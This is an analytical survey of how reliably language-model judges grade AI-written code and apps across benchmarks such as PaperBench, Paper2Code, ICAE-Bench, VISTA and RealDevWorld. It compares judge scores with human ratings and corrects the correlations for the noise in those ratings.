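Starace and colleagues tested SimpleJudge on JudgeEval, a separate benchmark of partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some made by altering the authors' code. Human experts graded every leaf. The rubrics are long enough for at least several hundred verdicts, but Starace and colleagues don't give the exact number. The table shows F1, averaged across papers, for SimpleJudge with different models.

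| Model | All leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, which did almost as well as o1 for less than a tenth of the cost. They estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

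PaperBench calls the o3-mini judge a reasonable stand-in for a human. Its accuracy was 0.83, so it got about one leaf in six wrong. The paper treats the human grades as correct and doesn't report how often human graders agreed with each other. If PaperBench's experts disagreed as often as the DevAI raters did before their debate (on 10% to 30% of requirements), the judge might agree with one of them about as often as another expert would, but nobody has shown this.

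The error rate also depends on the submission. With o3-mini as the agent, submissions earned only 5.1% of the credit for code leaves. Wrong passes can't account for more than that 5.1%, so the judge must have been much stricter on these weak submissions than a uniform error rate of one in six would suggest.

The judge's score of 0.72 on Code Development leaves is more worrying, because agents earned nearly all their credit there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, scored 21.0% overall, with 35.4% on code, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results. PaperBench also has a variant, Code-Dev, which grades only the code leaves and doesn't run the submission. This cuts the grading cost to about $10 per paper but relies entirely on the type of verdict the judge gets wrong most often. For o1, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48.

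### Paper2Code's two grading modes

Seo and colleagues built PaperCoder, a system that plans a repository, analyses each file it will need and then writes the code. To test it, they chose 90 papers from three 2024 conferences, considering only papers whose authors had released reasonably short repositories. GPT-4o scored the repositories of all the candidate papers, and the researchers kept the 30 highest-scoring papers from each conference, so the authors' code in this benchmark was selected partly for its score from a model judge.

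A plain judge, o3-mini with high reasoning effort, grades the generated repositories. In both modes it follows nearly the same steps:

1. Read the paper and identify the methods, algorithms and experimental steps that matter.
2. In the reference-based mode only, study how the authors' repository implements them.
3. Examine the generated repository for missing steps, logical errors and departures from the paper.
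4. Write a critique of each problem and label its severity as high, medium or low.
5. Give a single score from 1 to 5.

A missing main algorithm is a high-severity problem, a faulty training loop is medium, and a different random seed is low. On the five-point scale, 3 means some core components are right but there are notable errors, and 5 means the repository implements everything important correctly. No formula converts the critiques into a score, so the weight of each critique depends on the model. Seo and colleagues typically sample eight answers and average the scores.

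Showing the judge the authors' code changes the standard as well as the evidence. To score a 5, a program must match that code's quality, and the judge must compare individual functions with their counterparts. This could help the judge notice a step that the paper mentions only briefly. It could also lead the judge to penalise a correct program for being organised differently, although the prompt tells it to ignore script organisation and minor details.

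PaperCoder's average scores at the three conferences were between 3.68 and 3.83 with the reference, and between 4.73 and 4.77 without it. Repositories by the papers' own authors, graded without a reference, averaged between 4.80 and 4.84. Seo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these scores and PaperCoder's scores without a reference, and conclude that PaperCoder's code is close to the authors' in quality. Another explanation is that when most repositories score above 4.7, the judge has little room left on the scale to distinguish good code from very good code.

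Neither mode runs the code. When Seo and colleagues ran PaperCoder's 90 repositories without fixing anything, only four worked. Most of the failures came from missing packages or broken imports. These are usually easy to fix, and the judge's prompt doesn't cover them. In a closer study of five repositories, an average of 0.81% of lines needed changing. Four of the five then reproduced at least part of the paper, but the fifth had a faulty loss function that stopped its model from learning as intended. A score of 4.7 evidently measures how well the code appears to follow the paper, roughly as PaperBench's Code Development leaves do.

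### The authors' rankings

Seo and colleagues also asked researchers to rank repositories generated from papers on which they were first author. The study covered 21 papers, each with ten anonymous repositories in three groups. The first group compared PaperCoder running on four models. The second compared it with simpler versions that wrote all the code in one go from the full paper or from the abstract alone. The third compared it with ChatDev and MetaGPT, two general systems for writing software.

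Human raters gave PaperCoder an average rank of 1.22 out of three against the simpler versions and 1.13 against the general systems. Its ranks based on the judge's scores were 1.08 and 1.04, both with and without the reference. The rank correlation between the o3-mini judge and the human raters was 0.78 with the reference and 0.73 without it. With GPT-4o as the judge, it was 0.74 and 0.71.

First authors are well placed to judge an implementation because they know what their method should do. But they spent an average of 45 minutes on all ten repositories, or less than five minutes each, which left little time to run anything or trace a subtle error. PaperBench's experts needed at least 12 hours for one submission. Some comparisons were also easy, since code written from an abstract will usually omit much of the method. Seo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 between annotators, which is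 hard to interpret because each annotator was assigned their own paper.

### Can the judge do without the reference?

Across the benchmark, scores from the two modes had a correlation of 0.79. Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that reference-free grading can stand in for reference-based grading. They are probably right about comparing systems. When they built up PaperCoder one stage at a time, average scores ranked the six versions almost identically in both modes, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. But PaperCoder scored about a point lower with the reference, a difference that correlation doesn't measure. The choice of mode therefore matters to a team that wants to know how good a repository is, and not just which of two is better.

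The correlation also can't show that either mode is right, because the same model grades in both, with nearly the same prompt. If it tends to give long, tidy repositories higher scores, it will do so in both modes, which strengthens the correlation. PaperCoder's repositories average about 14,300 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 3,400 to 6,200 for the other systems, so ranking by length alone would also put PaperCoder first.

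But length doesn't fully explain the scores. The version that writes code in one go from the full paper produces shorter repositories than ChatDev and MetaGPT, yet on the ICML papers it scored 3.28 with the reference, against their 2.97 and 2.75. The human rankings are further evidence that the scores reflect real quality. So is a check on 30 papers, in which scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with those from o3-mini.

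Using the authors' code as a reference improved the correlation with human rankings by only 0.05 for o3-mini and 0.03 for GPT-4o. With 21 papers, differences this small could easily be chance. The available evidence suggests that a judge doesn't need the reference when the programs differ a lot in quality. It is less informative about good programs with subtle faults, where the reference should help most.

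*PaperCompiler* (Liu, Pham and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of such a fault. One method builds a component for every valid way of grouping a set of indices, but PaperCoder's code kept only one grouping and so lost most of the components. Their system, also called PaperCompiler, turns the paper into explicit requirements for each file to prevent such simplifications. They tested both systems on the 90 papers, using o3-mini to write the code and the same model with high effort to judge it.

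| Grading mode | PaperCoder | PaperCompiler | Gain | Share of the gap to 5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reference | 4.56 | 4.78 | 0.22 | 49% |
| P2C-Ex (revised, without reference) | 4.54 | 4.73 | 0.19 | 42% |
| With reference | 3.65 | 4.15 | 0.51 | 37% |

Liu and colleagues see the larger gain with the reference as a sign that PaperCompiler is better at details that grading from the paper alone can miss. The last column, calculated from their averages, makes this less certain because PaperCompiler closed a larger share of the remaining gap without the reference. PaperCoder already scored so close to 5 in that mode that no system could have gained 0.51. PaperCompiler still does better than PaperCoder in all three modes.

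The absolute scores are also unstable. PaperCoder's average without a reference was about 4.74 in the original study and 4.56 in this comparison, where the papers' text was extracted differently and a lower-effort model wrote the code. That drop of 0.18 is almost as large as PaperCompiler's gain in the same mode.

### Later tests of the judges, and current scores

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced P2C-Ex, the revised mode in the table, in *HiRAS*. They found that Paper2Code's reference-free judge is prone to hallucination, meaning that it makes claims the material doesn't support, so they also gave it information about the whole repository. They report that this reduces hallucination and brings the scores closer to those from reference-based grading. That is useful if the reference-based scores are right, but those scores also come from a model. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues,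 the P2C-Ex averages were within 0.05 of the original mode's and still far above the reference-based averages.

Hong and colleagues also graded PaperBench Code-Dev submissions with two judge models. In their own system, HiRAS, manager agents check and correct the work of other agents. The results below are for code written by the open model DeepSeek-V3.1.

| System | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: GPT-4o-mini |
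|---|---|---|
| PaperCoder | 40.8% | 34.9% |
| AutoReproduce | 41.5% | 35.8% |
| HiRAS | 57.4% | 43.1% |

The order is the same in both columns, but HiRAS's lead over PaperCoder falls from 16.6 points to 8.2. This is a fairly severe test, because GPT-4o-mini was the weakest model in JudgeEval, but the change in the lead does mean that a PaperBench score means little unless the judge is named.

Newer judge models haven't removed the problem. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests many frontier models on checking rubric criteria for research and coding tasks, and finds substantial noise in their verdicts. A majority vote over repeated verdicts helps, but each extra vote adds less. Checking several criteria at once saves money but reduces accuracy. Starace and colleagues had tried something similar, merging the lower branches of a rubric into single questions.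 For one submission this cut the cost tenfold with little loss of accuracy, but the results in other cases were unsatisfactory.

*SA-Bench* (2026) scores each claim about the implementation on five levels and sorts the deviations into four categories. This gives a developer more information than a pass or fail, but it makes judging harder because the judge must distinguish degrees of faithfulness.

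Reported scores have risen since 2025. On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4% in the original study, PaperCoder later reached 60.9% with OpenAI's o3, and HiRAS reached 64.1% with a Claude Sonnet model, all with o3-mini as the judge. People who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 72.4% on the code leaves of three papers, taking the best of three attempts. The full benchmark remains much harder. HiRAS scored 21.5% on it with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the coder and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These systems run on models now well behind the best available, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do.

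## Judges given a reference: data conversion, repositories and design files

In Paper2Code, showing the judge the authors' code made little difference, but many of the programs being compared differed widely in quality. A reference solution should help more when a program is mostly right and its fault is small. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) tested judges on this kind of work, with and without a reference.

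### Converting neuroscience data

Zhang and Branson chose eight papers with public recordings of brain activity in mice. Laboratories store such recordings in very different ways, which makes them hard to combine. A coding agent received a paper with its data and code, and had to write a script to convert the data into one common format. A supplied program then trained a decoder on the converted data. A decoder is a model that predicts from brain activity what the mouse is seeing or doing. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each attempted every dataset three times, which gave 48 conversions.

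Many steps have more than one good answer. In one dataset, two microscopes recorded at about 11 and 31 frames a second. The reference keeps each recording at its own rate, but converting everything to 30 frames a second is also defensible. One agent averaged the activity over blocks of 750 milliseconds, which removed much of the detail, and the decoder still scored higher than with the reference. Other mistakes are simple but easy to miss. One archive codes a choice to the left as +1 and to the right as −1, and Claude Code assumed the opposite in all three attempts. Swapping the two labels throughout doesn't make them harder to predict, so checking the decoder's accuracy can't catch the mistake.

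Zhang and Branson therefore graded the decisions behind each conversion as well as the result. They wrote a reference conversion for every dataset, with a document that explains each decision. Then both of them independently rated 1,236 decisions by the agents, without knowing which agent had made which. The scale had five grades:

- Incorrect: the decision is an error.
- Concerning: it isn't strictly wrong but could reduce the quality or robustness of the data.
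- OK: it is valid but not ideal.
- Match: it agrees with the reference.
- Better: it improves on the reference.

The two sets of ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.607. If the top three grades count as acceptable and the bottom two as mistakes, the raters agreed on 90% of decisions.

### What the reference changed

The judges were also Claude Code and Codex, running on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. They received the conversion script, the agent's notes and the log of its work. In one condition they also received the reference conversion and the document explaining it. In the other they had to rely on the original paper and its code.

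The judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.25 without the reference and about 0.50 with it. The second figure is the fairer comparison with the humans' 0.607, because the human raters also had the reference, which they had written.

The next table shows how well the other raters found the 159 mistakes, taking the first human's ratings as correct. Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa are calculated from the published counts.

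| Rater | Mistakes found | False alarms | Precision | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 95 (60%) | 59 | 62% | 90% | 0.55 |
| Claude, no reference | 45 (28%) | 87 | 34% | 84% | 0.22 |
| Claude, with reference | 114 (72%) | 219 | 34% | 79% | 0.35 |
| Codex, no reference | 89 (56%) | 234 | 28% | 75% | 0.24 |
| Codex, with reference | 137 (86%) | 332 | 29% | 71% | 0.30 |
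| Both judges flag it, with reference | 107 (67%) | 191 | 36% | 80% | 0.36 |

Without the reference, both judges had low precision and missed many of the mistakes. With it, their recall improved greatly, and both found more of the mistakes than the second human did. But their precision hardly changed, and roughly two of every three decisions they flagged were acceptable to the first human.

Raw agreement fell for both judges when they received the reference, but kappa rose. Kappa is the better measure here because a judge that accepted every decision would have reached 87% raw agreement, more than any of the model judges.

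Zhang and Branson found that the informed judges were rigid and literal, often marking a decision as incorrect because it differed superficially from the reference. The instructions may have contributed to this. Human raters could give "OK" to a valid choice that was somewhat worse than the reference, but the judges were told to reserve it for a choice that was "equally as justified". That left no obvious grade for a slightly worse but valid choice except "concerning", which could account for some of the false alarms, though probably not for 332 of them.

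Using a judge from another company did not solve the problem. When given the reference, Claude wrongly flagged about 20% of acceptable decisions, whether Claude or Codex had made them, and Codex wrongly flagged about 30% in both cases.

The informed judges agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.726) more than with either human. Each judge agreed with itself about as well when Zhang and Branson repeated its ratings on one dataset (0.79 for Claude and 0.72 for Codex). Zhang and Branson conclude that the two models share a standard that differs from the human one. The difference could also arise because human ratings are noisier, which would lower any correlation that involves a person. A second benchmark is a good case for working out how much this noise matters.

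### ICAE-Bench: an existing repository as the reference

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 tasks derived from open-source repositories in 12 programming languages. A developer agent starts with a vague request and can ask up to 16 questions. A model playing the client answers them using only a prepared record.

One of the two ways to use the original repository as a reference is to compare a new program's behaviour with it. Peng and colleagues turned the repository's tests into pairs of inputs and expected outputs, which work on a new program whatever its structure or language. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of all test cases. These include extra cases for unusual inputs, which the researchers accepted if the original program passed them. This check doesn't ensure that the extra cases are fair, because the original's treatment of a malformed file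 may be only one of several reasonable choices. For the converted tests, the researchers also had a model build each program from the full requirements, and corrected the tests or the requirements where it failed. They don't report doing this for the extra cases.

The other use concerns code. A critic model reads the new and original source code without running either, and gives three scores:

- Semantic similarity measures whether the new program does what the original promises.
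- API similarity measures whether it offers other programs the same functions, under similar names.
- Design quality measures how well its architecture suits a project of that size. The critic is told to judge this on its own merits and ignore likeness to the original.

The six models averaged between 5.5% and 12.1% on API similarity, but these scores are weak evidence of how good their code is, because the written requirements deliberately omit the original class and method names. Although an agent can learn the main entry point by asking, it has to invent most of the other names.

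To check the critic, three graduate students independently scored 200 of the generated repositories from 0 to 100, using the same definitions. The critic's scores correlated with the students' average ratings at 0.372 for semantic similarity, 0.381 for API similarity and 0.471 for design quality. The students were also inconsistent with one another, with single-rater intraclass correlations (consistency version) of only 0.240, 0.320 and 0.367 for the same three measures.

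### How noisy ratings limit a judge's correlation

Suppose that each repository has an underlying score, the average that a very large group of such students would give it. Each student's rating is this score plus some personal error. With an intraclass correlation of 0.240, 24% of the variation in one student's ratings is real and 76% is error. Averaging three students divides the error variance by three, so the share of real variation in the average, called its reliability, is

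0.240 / (0.240 + 0.760/3) = 0.49

Now imagine a perfect judge that always gives the underlying score. Its correlation with the students' average would be the square root of the reliability, √0.49 = 0.70, because the remaining error in the average has nothing to do with the judge. No judge can be expected to do better, unless its errors happen to resemble those of these particular students. For an imperfect judge,

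observed correlation = correlation with the underlying score × √reliability

The critic's correlation of 0.372 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.372/0.70 = 0.53 with the underlying score. Peng and colleagues don't make this correction, but they report the figures needed for it.

| | Semantic similarity | API similarity | Design quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic and average of three students | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
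| Highest expected for any judge | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Critic and underlying score | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Critic and one student | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| One student and another | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison with people. Measured against a single student, the critic does about as well as another student would. The critic's 0.37 and the students' 0.24 do not show that the critic is better than a person, because averaging raised only the critic's figure. The calculation assumes that the errors of the students and the critic are independent, and it relies on an intraclass correlation estimated from only three people, so the second decimal place means little.

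Matching a student is also an easy standard to meet here, because a student has to sum up a comparison with a whole repository, which averages 35,533 lines of code, in one score out of 100. Zhang and Branson, who rated one decision at a time against a written explanation, agreed with each other much better. The critic also has problems beyond noise, since even the corrected correlations are far below 1. Its scores differed from the students' average by 12 to 18 points, depending on the measure. For semantic similarity, the typical error was 15 points, while the best and worst of the six models were only 11 points apart. The critic may still rank models sensibly over 480 tasks, but its score for a single repository is close to useless.

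The same correction helps with the puzzle about the informed judges in the neuroscience study, whose average correlation with the humans was 0.48. The two humans' scores correlated at 0.607 and the two judges' at 0.726, so noise alone would limit the judge–human correlation to √(0.607 × 0.726) = 0.66. Dividing 0.48 by 0.66 gives 0.73, but the result would be close to 1 if the judges and the humans had the same standard. Noise explains part of the gap, but Zhang and Branson are probably right that the judges' standard is different.

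The correlation between the two judges without a reference was only 0.40, and their corrected correlation with the humans was 0.48. The reference apparently made the judges more consistent with each other and moved their shared standard closer to the human one.

### VISTA: a design file as the reference

*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses designs rather than a program as its reference. The benchmark gives coding agents designs for 18 complete applications, ten for the web and eight for Android phones, made in the design tool Figma. The agent receives a picture of every page, a file listing the position of each element, and written requirements. It must deliver a running application with a database behind it.

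A design shows where a button belongs, but the name of its layer often doesn't reveal what it should do. Human annotators therefore marked 8,487 interactive components. For each one they recorded its position, the type of interaction and, for a link, the page it should open. A script then checks the finished application against these records, with no language model deciding the verdict. For a "Create task" button that should open a form, the steps are roughly these:

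1. The script opens the page in a browser, or in an emulator for Android.
2. It looks for an element that fits the annotated button's position and type, and its identifier if it has one. How well the best candidate fits gives a localization score L between 0 and 1.
3. It clicks the element and looks for the expected change, in this case a form appearing. This gives a behaviour score B between 0 and 1, with partial credit for weaker evidence.
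4. It multiplies L by B.

The score for the whole application is the average over the n components that count:

S = (1/n) Σ LᵢBᵢ

Multiplying the scores prevents one success from compensating for an unrelated failure. If one button is perfectly placed but does nothing, and another works but looks nothing like the design, the average localization and behaviour scores are both 0.5, but the joint score is 0. Purely decorative elements don't count, and if a page can't be reached, all its components score 0.

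Among 14 coding agents, the best joint scores were 0.553 on the web and 0.378 on Android. On the web, 13 of the 14 scored lower on behaviour than on localization. Guo and colleagues also examined web applications from 12 of the agents and found that 90.1% of the applications had at least one unresponsive control.

They checked the two halves of the score against people separately. For localization, three annotators rated how faithfully 40 web applications followed the designs, without knowing which agent had built them. The Spearman correlation between localization and their average rating was 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.86). The annotators agreed with each other much more than the students in ICAE-Bench did, with an average correlation of 0.76 between pairs. By the calculation above, a perfect measure could reach about 0.95, so noise in the human ratings explains only a small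 part of why localization fell short of 1. CLIP, an off-the-shelf measure of image similarity, had a correlation of 0.04 on 20 applications, with an extremely wide interval (−0.49 to 0.58). This is weak evidence that a reference design is of limited use without a sensible way to compare against it.

For behaviour, three raters looked at screenshots taken before and after 24 interactions. The script agreed with them in 88% of cases, with a kappa of 0.68. An earlier rule, which passed a link only if it changed the page's web address, had agreed in only 50%. Many modern applications replace a page's content without changing its address, so the rule failed working links. It also passed links that changed the address but led to an error page or some other fallback. Guo and colleagues found the problem through these inspections and switched to checking the content. The 88% seems to come from the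 same 24 cases, so it may be optimistic. With so few cases, it is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 96%. They report no equivalent human check for Android.

### When a reference is worth having

VISTA's reference has an advantage over the other two because the developer has seen it. A client who supplies a design has asked for that design, so moving a button to the opposite corner is a real fault. The neuroscience agents never saw the reference conversion, and some of the choices in it were arbitrary. For example, it measured one input in minutes, while Codex used seconds. The instructions didn't specify a unit and the decoder works equally well with either, but the automatic comparison with the reference counted the difference against Codex.

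Visible references have the drawback of narrowing the task. Guo and colleagues let agents choose any programming framework, but web agents must attach exact identifiers to a few elements on each page and list every page's address. These requirements form an interface contract like those in other benchmarks, though a fairly light one.

References also take a lot of work to make. A scientist had to understand each neuroscience paper well enough to write the conversion and justify every step, and Zhang and Branson say this limited them to eight datasets. Peng and colleagues could reach 480 tasks because they used existing repositories.

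Once the reference existed, the Claude judge typically took five or six minutes to grade a conversion. Zhang and Branson used their two judges together to compare newer models and different prompts, and the best combination, Opus 5 with a revised prompt, averaged 91%. Such a ranking isn't entirely reliable, because an agent that often finds valid alternatives to the reference will lose more points than one that happens to make the same choices as the reference's author.

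A more cautious approach is to use the judge to select which decisions a person should check. With the reference, Codex flagged 469 of the 1,236 decisions (38%), and these included 86% of the mistakes. A scientist could review only those and dismiss the false alarms. Without the reference, Codex flagged 323 decisions, which included only 56% of the mistakes.

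## RealDevWorld: an agent that tests an application by using it

Most people who ask for an app have no reference solution or annotated design to compare it with, so they open the app and try it out. RealDevWorld, which researchers at the company DeepWisdom and several universities released in August 2025, has an agent do this. It consists of a set of tasks, RealDevBench, and a judge, AppEvalPilot. According to *You Don't Know Until You Click*, the judge's scores for features correlate at 0.85 with those of human testers. In a later study with different apps, however, it agreed with people less often than a judge that passed everything would have.

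### The tasks

RealDevBench has 194 tasks. Half are for displaying content, such as portfolio sites, and the rest are for data analysis, games and dashboards. Each task has a short description, a list of features and, in many cases, materials such as images or data files. In one, the user supplies a year of personal income and expenses and asks for a finance tracker. Its six features include a chart of monthly trends, a progress bar for the budget and a monthly report. The request doesn't specify function names, file names or a layout, so the developer has much more freedom than in DevAI.

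The researchers took the requests from an existing collection and from freelancing sites such as Upwork. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded the requests into feature lists, using the documentation of popular open-source projects as a guide.

### How the judge tests an app

AppEvalPilot first turns the request into 15 to 20 test cases. It prompts a language model to act as a professional test engineer, cover every requirement and leave out anything not directly related to the requirements.

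The agent then carries out the tests on the running app. It gets screenshots and the accessibility tree, a structured list of the on-screen buttons, fields and text that screen readers also use. It writes short programs that move the mouse or press keys. After the tests, a model compares the agent's report with each test case and marks the case as pass, fail or uncertain.

The paper illustrates the process with one test sequence on two web pages whose forms behave differently. Suppose the test is that a visitor can send a message through a contact form. On the first page, the agent scrolls down to the form, enters a name and a message, clicks "Send" and sees a confirmation, so the test passes. On the second page, a "Get in touch" button opens the form in a pop-up window. The agent finds the button and fills in the form, but clicking "Submit" does nothing, so the test fails. The same test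 case covers both layouts, which a fixed browser script couldn't do.

Two of the agent's instructions could cause mistakes. One is "Trust your operations completely", which means that if a click doesn't produce the expected result, the agent should conclude that the function is missing. A misplaced click then counts against the app. The other lets the agent check one of several similar items, such as social media links, and assume that the others work.

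### Agreement with human testers

The researchers had Lovable, a commercial app generator, build apps for 49 of the tasks. Three professional testers assessed each app independently, and a senior tester reviewed their work. For the accuracy figures, the testers carried out the test cases that AppEvalPilot had written. For the feature scores, they designed their own tests for every feature on the list.

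| Judge | Accuracy on test cases | Correlation on features | Minutes per app | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppEvalPilot | 0.92 | 0.85 | 9.0 | $0.26 |
| Browser-Use | 0.76 | 0.58 | 13.5 | $1.13 |
| UI-TARS | 0.75 | 0.29 | 8.7 | $0.17 |
| WebVoyager with Claude | 0.74 | 0.43 | 1.6 | $0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 0.68 | 0.23 | 9.2 | $1.01 |

The other four judges are general-purpose agents and models for operating software. The testers passed 65% of the test cases, so a judge that passed everything would have had an accuracy of 0.65. AppEvalPilot did far better, with a reported accuracy of 0.92 and a kappa of about 0.81 (calculated from the published rates). The paper's conclusion gives the accuracy as "up to 87%", which may be left over from an earlier draft, but the abstract, the results table and the project's web page, *Latest Research in AI Development*, all support 0.92.

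AppEvalPilot marked 74% of the test cases as passed, nine points more than the testers did. Its error rate was 8%, so, allowing for rounding, nearly all its errors must have been false passes. If so, it missed about a quarter of the failures that the testers found. In one example, it accepted a playlist of three songs when the test required 10 to 15. In another, it passed a travel blog's map because the map was visible, although the requirement implied that the map should also work.

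The scoring also counts "uncertain" as a fail, whether it comes from the testers or the judge. This is sensible for a cautious buyer, but the agent gets credit for a correct verdict when it gives up on a broken feature. The published accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish between detecting a fault and failing to reach a conclusion.

The paper doesn't report how often the testers agreed with one another. Because all 49 apps came from Lovable, the validation provides little evidence of how well the judge works on apps with other designs or more faults. The researchers still used the judge to compare 11 systems and models, whose scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.78.

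### Scores for code and appearance

The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the 49 apps as a plain judge, once from the source code and once from their appearance. Its code scores deviated from the human scores about 2.8 times as much as AppEvalPilot's did, and its appearance scores about 3.3 times as much. The choice of judge also affected the ranking of app generators. On a set of 54 tasks, AppEvalPilot scored Lovable at 0.74 and Bolt at 0.54, but the code judge put Bolt ahead, 0.69 to 0.58.

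The comparison put the plain judge at a disadvantage. An attractive app can be broken, so a score for appearance isn't a reliable measure of whether features work. The code judge had to apply "rigorous real-world high standards", and its scoring guide gave functional correctness only 25 points out of 100. The rest went to user experience, maintainability, reliability and security. A feature needed more than 75 points to pass, so one that worked could fail because of untidy code. A plain judge might have agreed more closely with the testers if it had been asked only whether each feature worked. In WebDevJudge, which the next section covers, an agentic judge did worse than plain ones.

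### A second test, with different apps

Two of RealDevWorld's developers took part in a later study of AppEvalPilot. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 429 cases from RealDevBench, using apps built by Atoms, another commercial generator. Two test engineers labelled each case, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The 429 cases came from a pool of 662, and the two engineers agreed on 92.3% of that pool, with a kappa of 0.73.

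The table compares AppEvalPilot with DiagEval, an extension that investigates its failed tests. The false passes and kappas are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Accuracy | False fails | False passes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing every case | 78.8% | 0 | 91 | 0 |
| AppEvalPilot with Gemini 3 Flash | 65.0% | 132 | 18 | 0.28 |
| AppEvalPilot with Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 104 | 25 | 0.32 |
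| DiagEval with Gemini 3 Flash, one round | 78.6% | 70 | 22 | 0.46 |
| DiagEval with Gemini 3 Flash, two rounds | 81.6% | 50 | 29 | 0.49 |

AppEvalPilot's accuracy was more than 20 points lower than in the original study, and most of its errors were now false fails. The cause of the drop is unclear because the apps, the underlying models and the labellers had all changed. Researchers introducing an improvement also have little reason to tune the old version carefully. Still, AppEvalPilot's accuracy of 0.92 on Lovable's apps evidently didn't guarantee similar accuracy on apps from elsewhere.

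Hong and colleagues explain the false fails by pointing out that a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. If the agent adds a habit to a habit tracker and sees it appear, at least one route through the app works. If the attempt fails, the agent has ruled out only the route it tried. It may have clicked the wrong place, missed a control further down the page, misread the result or met a temporary glitch.

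DiagEval therefore responds to a failed test in four steps:

1. A second model reads the log, suggests the likely cause and chooses a step to restart from.
2. It proposes further attempts, which can take another route to the same goal, look for hidden parts of the page or repeat the action.
3. The agent carries out up to three of them, starting with those most likely to reveal whether the app or the agent is at fault.
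4. If any attempt succeeds, the verdict becomes a pass. Otherwise, each failure strengthens the case against the app.

A score p, which starts at 0.5, represents the case against the app. After a failed attempt it becomes

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)γ)

Here γ reflects how easily such an attempt could fail in a working app. When the attempt tries another route to the same goal, γ is 0.6, so one failure raises p to 0.625 and a second raises it to 0.735. DiagEval stops and confirms the fail once p reaches 0.7. Hong and colleagues set these values by hand and don't treat p as a true probability.

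Two rounds of this corrected 82 of the 132 false fails but turned 11 of the 73 correct fails into passes. DiagEval never re-examines a pass, so it can only add to the false passes. The benefit outweighed the harm here because 79% of the cases worked, but the balance would be less favorable for an app with many faults. Part of the gain comes from trying again, since two plain reruns would have corrected 46% of the false fails, compared with 62% for DiagEval. Its final kappa of 0.49 is still well below the 0.73 between the two engineers.

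### Tests the judge never wrote

AppEvalPilot's accuracy of 0.92 covers only the test cases it wrote. Suppose an app has 20 behaviours worth testing and the judge writes tests for 13. If the testers agree with 12 of its 13 verdicts, its accuracy is 92%, and the seven missing tests don't affect the figure. The correlation of 0.85 is better evidence because the testers designed their own tests for that comparison. But they still worked from the feature list, so both they and the judge could miss a fault in something the list didn't mention.

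In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how large such gaps can be. Human annotators wrote checklists for 100 apps built with Lovable, averaging 17.5 items each. Ten language models then wrote their own checklists from the original requests, and another model matched the items by meaning. The models' checklists covered only 60% to 66% of the human items, although in a sample they were slightly longer, at about 19 items per app.

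Coverage was highest for the main functions, at 76% to 83%. It was 40% to 54% for constraints, such as preventing double-booking of a meeting room. Users rarely spell out such constraints, and AppEvalPilot may be especially likely to miss them because its prompt excludes tests that aren't directly related to the stated requirements.

The missing items led GPT-5.1 to find fewer faults. With its own checklists, it found 33.3% of the faults the annotators had recorded, compared with 63.4% with the human checklists. The human checklists are also incomplete, and Kong and colleagues give no credit for a valid test the annotators hadn't thought of. Other benchmarks use test steps written in advance. *Vibe Code Bench*, by Tran, Nashold and colleagues, has more than 10,000 steps for 100 apps.

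### AUI-Gym: designing apps for the agent

An agent may fail at a task because the app is hard for it to use, and one response is to change the app. *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in its benchmark, AUI-Gym. The benchmark judges an interface by whether a computer-use agent (a model that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard) can complete tasks in it.

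AUI-Gym has 52 apps with 30 tasks each. GPT-5 proposed the tasks, and people removed the trivial or nonsensical ones. After a coding model builds an app, GPT-5 reads the app's code and decides whether it supports each task. If it does, GPT-5 writes a small check for success. If it doesn't, the task counts as a failure. For a task of logging five meals, the check might be that the app's meal counter shows at least five. Because GPT-5 writes the check after seeing the app, the coding model can choose any names.

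Lin and colleagues preferred these checks to a judge given only the final screenshot. Such judges agreed with the checks in 73.5% of cases, barely more than the 72.0% they would have reached by marking every case as a failure.

The agent then attempts the tasks. The coding model receives a summary of where the agent got stuck and redesigns the app. The next table shows the results before and after this feedback. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the agent's success rate on the tasks that the app supports.

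| Coding model | Tasks the app supports | Tasks the agent completes | Success on supported tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 24.5% → 25.7% | 36% → 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 42.1% → 41.3% | 7.3% → 11.7% | 17% → 28% |
| GPT-4o | 36.3% → 30.4% | 8.8% → 12.3% | 24% → 40% |

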